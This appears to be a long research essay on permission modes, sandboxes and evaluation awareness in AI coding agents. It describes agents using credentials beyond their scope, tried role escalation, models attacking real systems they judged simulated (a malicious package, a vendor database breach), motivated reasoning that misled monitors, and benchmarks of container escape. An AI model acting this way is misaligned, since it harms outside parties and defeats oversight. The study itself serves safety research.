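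Let *q* be the share of sessions that are loose. If sessions are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* sessions is loose is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 2% and *n* = 200, the probability is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. With *q* = 25%, it is about 94% after ten sessions.

Real sessions are not independent, because users have habits. If 2% of users always relax permissions and the rest never do, a model working for one randomly chosen user has only a 2% chance of getting a session with relaxed permissions, however long it works. A careful user's habits therefore protect that user's own files, but they don't stop a model that could achieve its aim on any user's computer, because across millions of sessions some will certainly have relaxed permissions.

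Three things besides relaxed permissions must hold before the model exploits a session. First, it must have the same goal in every session, or at least in those with relaxed permissions. Such a goal has to come from the model's training, the harness or the project's files. A goal that comes from the task, such as getting a blocked download to work, normally ends with the task. Most of the known cases of models crossing boundaries involve task goals, which give a model no reason to wait for a later session.

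The model must also recognise the mode. Codex makes this easy by telling the model its current limits and any changes to them. But the mode doesn't reliably show what the agent can reach. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. In a session set up that way, the model would face no permission prompts, but it would also find little worth taking.

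Finally, the model must hold back in every strict session, which is the hardest condition to meet. If the goal and the recognition are both present in only half of the loose sessions, the chance of acting at least once in 200 sessions falls from 98% to 87%. But if the model has a 1% chance of slipping in each of the 196 strict sessions, it has an 86% chance of slipping at least once. To keep that chance below 10%, it would have to slip, on average, less than once in about 1,900 strict sessions. A slip may also leave evidence, such as a denied request or a blocked command.

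### Waiting, opportunism and asking

Two other behaviours can look like waiting. An opportunistic agent uses a loose setting when it comes across one, but wasn't holding back before. An agent can also ask the user to loosen the boundary, openly or with a misleading explanation.

There is plenty of evidence that agents act opportunistically. OpenAI's agents used a login meant for installing packages to leave one another messages, and the models in Siren used credentials left within their reach. Anthropic reports cases from its staff's use of Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked both actions. There is no sign in either case that Claude had been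 waiting for a better moment to act.

Coding agents routinely ask for permission to go beyond their sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox and asked to go beyond it for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Most such requests are for mundane things like network calls. OpenAI also monitors for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many it has found.

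There is much less evidence of deliberate waiting. Neither Trębacz and colleagues nor Anthropic's posts on auto mode report a coding agent that held back an action it could have taken and then took it after the user relaxed the permissions. The closest case is the July incident, in which a handful of agents delayed an attack for a few hours, but they were coordinating with other agents.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that models never wait. The companies mostly evaluate one action or one session at a time, so they would probably miss a pattern spread over hundreds of sessions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not defend against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

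### Why wait when asking works?

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it reported 97% in its August post. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. To find out what users do when a request is unsafe, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

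The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. But Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people treat permission prompts as a formality, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests.

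In that experiment, a person let a single dangerous request through about 86% of the time. A model with such a user would have little reason to wait for a loose session, which takes an average of 50 tries at *q* = 2%. The one advantage of waiting is that the model avoids showing the action to someone who might refuse it and remember.

Fewer prompts may help people pay attention to the ones that remain. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it runs. *q* may therefore rise as a user gains experience. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and Anthropic expects problems to become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands.

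Auto mode isn't affected by fatigue, but it misses some overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of them and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If its misses were independent, the chance that at least one of five overeager actions got through would be 1 − 0.83^5, or about 61%. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a separate test on synthetic cases, so the two rates aren't comparable.

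When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops the agent from trying variations on the classifier indefinitely. But it also leaves the decision to a human, and human reviewers did worse than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. A user who hasn't seen a prompt for hours may read it more carefully, though.

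### Who can lift the boundary

Claude Code is designed to let Claude ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox has made it fail. The harness first prompts Claude to analyse the failure. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the request normally needs the user's permission. The request can go through without a permission prompt in bypass mode or under a rule that already allows the command.

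An exit like this requires a process outside the sandbox that is authorized to grant exceptions. Anthropic points out that a tired user's click, or a persuasive instruction planted by an attacker, can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so no outside process could exempt a command from the machine's limits. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but it left code execution inside.

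If nothing can grant an exception during the session, an agent gains nothing by waiting for relaxed permissions or asking for them. Legitimate work can't get an exception either, so a developer who needs one unusual network connection has to stop and reconfigure the environment. Anthropic considers this sealed design right for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, and considers exceptions more reasonable for programmers, who often can.

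Claude Code users can get closer to the sealed design by turning off the exit, so that a command must run in the sandbox unless the user has listed it as exempt. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released prototype tools that run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. An organisation can also remove the loosest modes. OpenAI's published settings for its own use of Codex allow only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, not full access. This sets *q* to zero for the boundary that full access would have removed.

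An agent might also try to relax its own permissions instead of waiting for the user to do it. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface. Claude Code also ignores a project's settings file if it sets bypass mode, so neither an agent nor a stranger's code can turn on bypass mode that way. These protections are weaker once bypass mode is on, because the agent can then write to most of the files that configure later sessions.

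### Permissions that outlast the task

Exceptions also matter after the work that justified them is over. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for temporary access that remains available after the subtask that needed it has ended. In one example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It needs to edit the second file only until the tests pass, but an ordinary list of permissions leaves that file editable for the whole run.

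Santos-Grueiro built a monitor called PORTICO that grants access for one subtask and withdraws it when an event the agent can't fake, such as a passing test, marks the end. He compared it with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Agents completed the tasks equally well under both. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after the subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. Access can therefore be withdrawn without reducing task completion. The experiment was built to include reuse, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would reuse old access unprompted.

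Lasting permissions accumulate easily in today's products. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to reach a new site, the user can allow it once or permanently. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any program it can write in Python. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had the same rule.

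Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. A user who switches from auto to Manual mode to be more careful may therefore bring back a blanket permission granted months ago.

The waiting argument changes considerably if relaxed permissions carry over between sessions. Suppose a user makes an exception in 1% of sessions. If each exception ends with its session, an average of two in 200 sessions have relaxed permissions. If exceptions never expire, every session after the first exception also has relaxed permissions, and the average rises to about 114. An agent that merely takes opportunities as they arise would then have more than fifty times as many, without deliberately waiting for them.

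Restrictions can also lapse without anyone lifting them. If a user tells Claude not to deploy anything before a review, auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment, and Claude can't lift the block by deciding that the review has happened. But the classifier rereads the conversation to find the instruction, which can disappear when a long conversation is condensed to save space. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

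Both companies have ways to make access expire. In auto mode, Claude can list the sites that a sandboxed command needs, and if the classifier approves, only that command gets access to them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two stages for Codex's cloud version. The setup stage has network access and any passwords it needs to install software. Codex removes the passwords before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default, so the relaxed permissions end before the model can act.

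### Changing only the mode

An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same model version identical tasks and varying only the permission mode. Each task would include a tempting action that the user has ruled out in every mode, such as opening a colleague's folder. Without that rule, an agent that did more in a relaxed mode might just be doing what the mode permits.

The action would also have to be possible in every mode, because a model that doesn't attempt something it knows will fail isn't showing restraint. Testers could tell the model that a strict mode is on without enforcing it, and run the test inside an outer sandbox that protects real systems. If the model took the forbidden action more often when it believed the mode was loose, it would have the disposition that the waiting argument depends on. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 2% would take roughly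 860 sessions in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

To tell deliberate waiting from that disposition, testers would loosen the permission mode midway and tell only half of the agents in advance. The warning would give an opportunist no reason to behave differently. A warned model that waits on purpose would put off the forbidden action until soon after the change. Testers could run the same test across sessions by leaving a note in the project saying that restrictions will ease next week.

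Existing comparisons of permission modes do not test whether an agent would wait for relaxed permissions. The testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in different modes. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. These figures measure how often an outsider's instructions led to harm, and some of the gap comes from auto-review blocking actions the model had already chosen.

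Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the model misbehaved whenever nobody was approving its actions, the rate might have been higher in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and tasks, and auto mode blocks many harmful actions before they take effect, so Claude could have attempted just as many in both modes. Checking this would require counting blocked attempts as well as completed ones.

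## Can a model tell a test from real use, and does it act differently?

Codex gives its model the current permission mode, but a model usually has to infer whether a session is a test. This matters because a safety test predicts behavior in real use only if the model acts the same way in both.

To adjust its behaviour to a test, a model has to find clues about where it is, conclude from them whether it is being tested, and act on that conclusion. There is good evidence that models can find the clues. But several models drew the wrong conclusion in 2026, when they mistook the real internet for part of an exercise. How such conclusions affect a model's behaviour is hard to measure, and two organisations that studied the same incident explain their results differently.

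### What an agent can learn from inside

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, UK AISI describes putting OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, into a sandbox on its research platform and telling the agent to find out how and why it was there. The sandbox blocked outside network access, apart from internal proxies that connected the agent to language models. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name, recognised the cloud provider and hardware, and reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It combined this with what it already knew about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

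AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found another way to recover the same information. A sandbox doesn't limit what a model can infer from the files and networks it can reach.

AISI had told the agent to investigate, so this is evidence that the agent can find such clues. It doesn't show how often an agent would look for them while fixing a bug.

AISI warns that an empty environment can itself signal a test, so removing every identifying detail may not hide one. A working programmer's computer fills up with old projects, half-finished files and messages from colleagues. Removing everything that could identify the laboratory removes much of this too, and makes the machine look unused. Testers can add invented material instead, but it has to be convincing. Anthropic gives the example of messages from simulated people, which can reveal a simulation because a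 language model wrote them.

Real use can also look like a test. Bypass mode is meant for isolated environments, and a fresh container holding one project looks a lot like an emptied sandbox. So some of the sessions with the loosest permissions may be the ones a model is most likely to mistake for tests.

### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

The four incidents Anthropic found in its transcripts were mistakes of this kind. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

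| Model | What it took its real targets for | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Other competitors' machines in a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
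| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Claude was right that it was taking a test but wrong about where the test ended. Researchers who study evaluation awareness usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Here the models mistook real systems for simulated ones, described them as part of an exercise, and attacked them.

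After a long search for an email address, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database. Earlier in the run, the model had remarked that PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", but at its next step it decided it was probably in a simulation. It later took the vendors' scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

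At first Anthropic mostly accepted the models' own accounts. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said about them.

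In one experiment, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. Part of that gap may be reasonable, because Mythos 5 had been told, falsely, that there was no internet access, and the copies had not. Anthropic also pointed out in July that security exercises often include realistic details.

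Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. The prompt can't explain the drop because it hadn't changed, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

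This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the environment was real and hid it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words showed signs of "this is real" at 19% of the 234 steps where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

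Training may explain why the error was in this direction. Anthropic thinks its models may assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because many of Claude's training environments are simulations. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but a model that learns to reason this way could cause damage when it is wrong.

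A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the prompts, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half.

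### Changing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether a model's beliefs affect its actions. Researchers took an incident transcript, edited what the model had seen or thought just before a key decision, and ran the model again from that point. If the belief drives the behaviour, changing the belief should change what the model does next.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went outside its sandbox about as often (45%) |
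| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Internal research model | Words added to its own reasoning | It stopped in 100% of runs if they said the situation was real, 14% if they were neutral and 0% if they said it was simulated |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
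| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system denying permission | It engaged in 23% of runs, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A firmer note in the user's instructions | It never engaged |

The three models responded to different things. Believing the company was real clearly mattered for the internal research model, though even without edits it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had originally recognised the real company. In July Anthropic had counted the original stop as an encouraging sign, but the reruns suggest it was partly luck. Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so more proof changed nothing, but it stopped on learning that it had no permission. Mythos 5 came to doubt that it was in a simulation but mostly carried on until the evidence was conclusive.

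Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the last thing it read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own steps came between the message and the decision. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity pushed it to continue and biased how it read new evidence.

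A static exploit's checks give the same answer whenever the evidence is the same, but copies of Mythos 5 interpreted identical evidence differently depending on what they had been doing beforehand. Showing that a model recognises a real system when asked therefore doesn't show that it will do so a thousand steps into a difficult task.

The edited transcripts were artificial. Each model continued from a point where it, or a copy of it, had already chosen a questionable course of action, and in the longer reruns another model simulated the results of its commands. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

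### Running the exercise again from the start

Anthropic also built a new simulation of the exercise, in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package. The rate was much lower for two newer models, at 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

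Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it said the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. No model caused severe harm in a run where it described both the infrastructure and the people as real.

This is only limited reassurance, because the models that called the environment simulated were correct this time. Reasoning such as "this is fake, so the attack is harmless" is less worrying when it is true, but Mythos 5 reasoned the same way on the real internet. The replication cannot show whether the newer models would have been better at telling a simulation from the real internet.

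A third simulation is closer to the work of a coding agent. Anthropic gave models tasks in software engineering, data work and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models therefore try to cross a boundary even when the exercise does not ask them to attack anything.

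### The incident at the UK institute

A second set of experiments comes from an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models through a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, the one with the fake accounts described earlier, Mythos 5 had decided to reach its target through an unrelated open-source project. The project's human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the prompts were faulty. XenoSpectrum reports that they prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such a prompt. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent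 had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarised the conversation, as a harness does on long tasks, up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer and the internet were real, and either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about its target.

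After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The clarity of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

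When a model argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same file in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

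In both organisations' experiments, telling Mythos 5 what it was not allowed to do worked better than giving it ordinary evidence that its surroundings were real. The stated rules in Siren had a similar effect. This is useful to developers because they can tell a coding agent its limits even if they can't control what it concludes about its surroundings.

### Two beliefs with opposite effects

A model that "thinks this is a test" may believe either that its targets are fake, so nobody can get hurt, or that somebody is testing how it behaves, so misconduct will count against it. Anthropic found that the first belief appeared to make harmful actions more likely. In AISI's experiments, the second belief generally led models not to attack. A tester who counts both as evaluation awareness could find no effect, because the two effects partly cancel out.

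Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the sessions it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests. It takes 90% of tests and 10% of real sessions for tests. Testers therefore see it misbehave in 0.5% of tests (5% of the other 10%), but it misbehaves in 4.5% of real sessions (5% of the other 90%).

Another model might recognise tests equally well but misbehave in 5% of the cases it classifies as fake and in none of those it classifies as real. Its misbehaviour rates in tests and in real use would then be the reverse of the first model's.

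| | Share the model takes for a test | Misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real | Misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Real use | 10% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The first model misbehaves nine times as often in real use as in the test, so in a million real sessions its developer would expect 5,000 cases of misbehaviour and get 45,000. The second model misbehaves less often in real use than in the test, but a million real sessions would still include 5,000 cases, all caused by a model that thought nobody could get hurt. Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident resembles this second pattern, if the model's reasoning reflected what it believed. Some models call their surroundings simulated even in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a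 simulation.

### Measuring suspicion

If testers knew how often a model suspected it was being tested, they could correct their results. In the first example, the model took a tenth of the tests as real, so dividing the measured 0.5% by 0.1 gives the true rate of 5%. But if the testers noticed its suspicion in only half of the tests, they would divide by 0.5 and get 1%. They would then expect 0.9% in real use, where the true figure is 4.5%.

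A model's suspicion that it is being tested is easy to miss. In 100 simulated hacking scenarios that AISI built after the incident, Mythos 5 considered in 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question itself may have prompted those answers, so the true rate during the task is unknown and may not fall between the two figures. AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

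Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of these runs. If it had suspected an alignment test in 45% of them, and suspicion had always stopped it, it could have tried in at most 55%. So either it suspected a test less often than its answers suggest, or it sometimes attacked despite suspecting one.

Rates also differ between models and kinds of test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, where testers most need the results to carry over to real use.

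OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a result very hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In a later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are a poor guide to what the model would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their experiments with edited summaries for the same reason.

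Instead of estimating how strongly a model suspects a test, testers can change that suspicion directly. For example, peralice told Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark, and the model cheated much less. The added line may also have reminded the model that cheating was wrong, so believing it was being tested may not explain the whole drop. A control prompt could mention good conduct without mentioning a benchmark. Testers could also make a simulation more convincing and see whether misbehaviour rises, but that takes far more work than adding a sentence.

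### Why did the newer models do better?

In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of AISI's incident on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why, with Anthropic saying only that better training may have contributed and AISI saying only that it could not rule out awareness of the test. Both explanations can be true, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the improvement came from training.

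The size of the improvement depends on the test. The figures below come from Anthropic's September replication and AISI's 100 scenarios.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because Anthropic also counted earlier steps, such as faking an identity, and its auditor pushed models to misbehave. Even so, a model that almost never acts harmfully in one simulation but does so in a third of runs in another has not simply learned to avoid such attacks.

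Anthropic's best evidence for training comes from Mythos 5. It trained one version partly on deliberately impossible tasks, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It released a version trained without these tasks because employees found that one more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions started from the same point, so the extra training probably caused much of the difference. But the scores came from simulated audits, and the training could also have made the model better at recognising an audit.

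In Anthropic's replication, the older Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, less often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. On that measure, the newer models look more like a return to normal than an advance. This suggests that part of what needs explaining is why Mythos 5 did so badly.

AISI's evidence for the other explanation is that the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Both a better-trained model and one that thought its values were being tested would write that.

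Suspicion alone could explain the fall from Mythos 5's 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in more than 99% of AISI's scenarios. If it suspected a test in 90% and always behaved well in those, its rate in the rest would be 3%, about a twentieth of Mythos 5's. Training, or something else about the model, would then account for most of the improvement. But the 3% would be ten times the measured rate, and a better guide to the model's behavior in sessions it takes as real.

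As with Siren, this correction is too small if the mildest scenarios are the only ones the model doesn't recognise as tests. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, which would test this directly. If Mythos 5.1's rate stayed near 0.3% as its suspicion fell, training would explain most of the low rate. A rise would mean that the rate had been low largely because the model recognised the test.

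## Testing a sandbox with fixed exploits or with an attacking model

A model's view of its situation complicates tests of the sandbox as well as tests of the model. A static exploit makes the same attempt every time, whether or not anyone is watching, so its result is easy to interpret. A model told to break out can find vulnerabilities that nobody listed, but it may also refuse, give up early or hold back. If it doesn't escape, the testers have to work out whether the sandbox stopped it or it didn't fully try.

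### Checking a design against known flaws

Barth and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that judging whether a system is secure means considering every possible attack. Since nobody can do that, they looked at the 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. For each flaw, they worked out which part of Chromium would have contained it. They placed 87 of them, or 67%, in the renderer.

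Of the 129 flaws, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code, which is the attack the sandbox is mainly meant to contain. Thirty-eight of these, or 70%, would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the other five could not be placed in either. Eight of the 11 came from passing poorly checked input to the operating system. Sandboxing more of the browser would probably not have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser has to make the system calls.

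These figures come from classifying reports, not from running exploits. A renderer flaw counts as mitigated on the assumption that the sandbox works, even though an attacker with a second flaw could still escape. The counts are also rough, since a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 bugs. People had found these flaws in browsers that mostly had no such sandbox, so few of those people can have been looking for ways to escape one.

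Besides testing against past flaws, browser makers use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail, and pay outsiders who report bugs. The Chromium Blog (2012) announced rewards for, among other things, a working exploit that starts with full control of a renderer and takes over the browser process. Human attackers were therefore testing the sandbox boundary itself, under the same assumption as Chromium's threat model, that the renderer is already compromised. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug rewards in 2025.

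A bounty hunter can adapt as well as a model can, but models can search far more code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched Chrome's code for flaws early in the year. It found one that would let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, one of the three things the 2008 design was supposed to prevent. The flaw had been there for more than 13 years, about as long as the reward for renderer-to-browser exploits had existed. Google still uses fuzzing, which it finds especially good at exposing bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the code. It also scans the same code more than once, because a model can find different things on different runs.

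Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a more direct attack on a browser's sandbox. The model works as if an attacker already controlled the process that displays web pages. It may change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside that process. Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules. Sandbox escapes are hard to find by fuzzing, and Mozilla says AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

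In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them for a single release. Mozilla doesn't say how many were sandbox escapes, and it generally doesn't build working exploits to check what an attacker could do with a bug. The numbers therefore measure how many weaknesses a model can find, not how often it could escape a sandbox.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

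SandboxEscapeBench tests containers, which many coding agents use as sandboxes. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network, but the processes share the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, published the benchmark at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each of the benchmark's 18 tasks has a planted weakness. Four are in orchestration, the software that manages many containers. Eight are in the runtime, which starts a container and sets its privileges, and six are in the kernel.

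Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is a line of text in a file on that machine, outside the container. A run counts as an escape only if the model submits the exact text. If the model gets out of the container, it is still inside the virtual machine.

The prompt tells the model that it is in a container, working as an authorised security researcher, and that its goal is to reach the host and read the flag. The prompt doesn't reveal the weakness. The model can run shell commands, usually with full control of the container, but has no search tool. Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five runs per task and 2.5 million tokens per run (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads or writes).

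A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others who rated the tasks independently largely agreed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

| Difficulty | Tasks | What an escape takes | Escape rate of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Spotting an obvious misconfiguration or using a well-known technique | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 7 | Knowing a specific flaw or working through several steps | 40% |
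| 4–5 | 5 | Adapting a complex exploit, often against the kernel | 0% |

Overall, the two models each escaped in about half of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18%, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that the easiest weaknesses to exploit readily arise in developer tools and hastily built agent prototypes. A coding agent's sandbox is more likely to have one of these than a rare kernel flaw.

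The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. At about $1 a run, all 90 runs for one model would cost roughly $100. The trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a single weakness may need a minimum amount of work before the model can succeed at all. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model that never escapes at one budget might still escape at a larger one.

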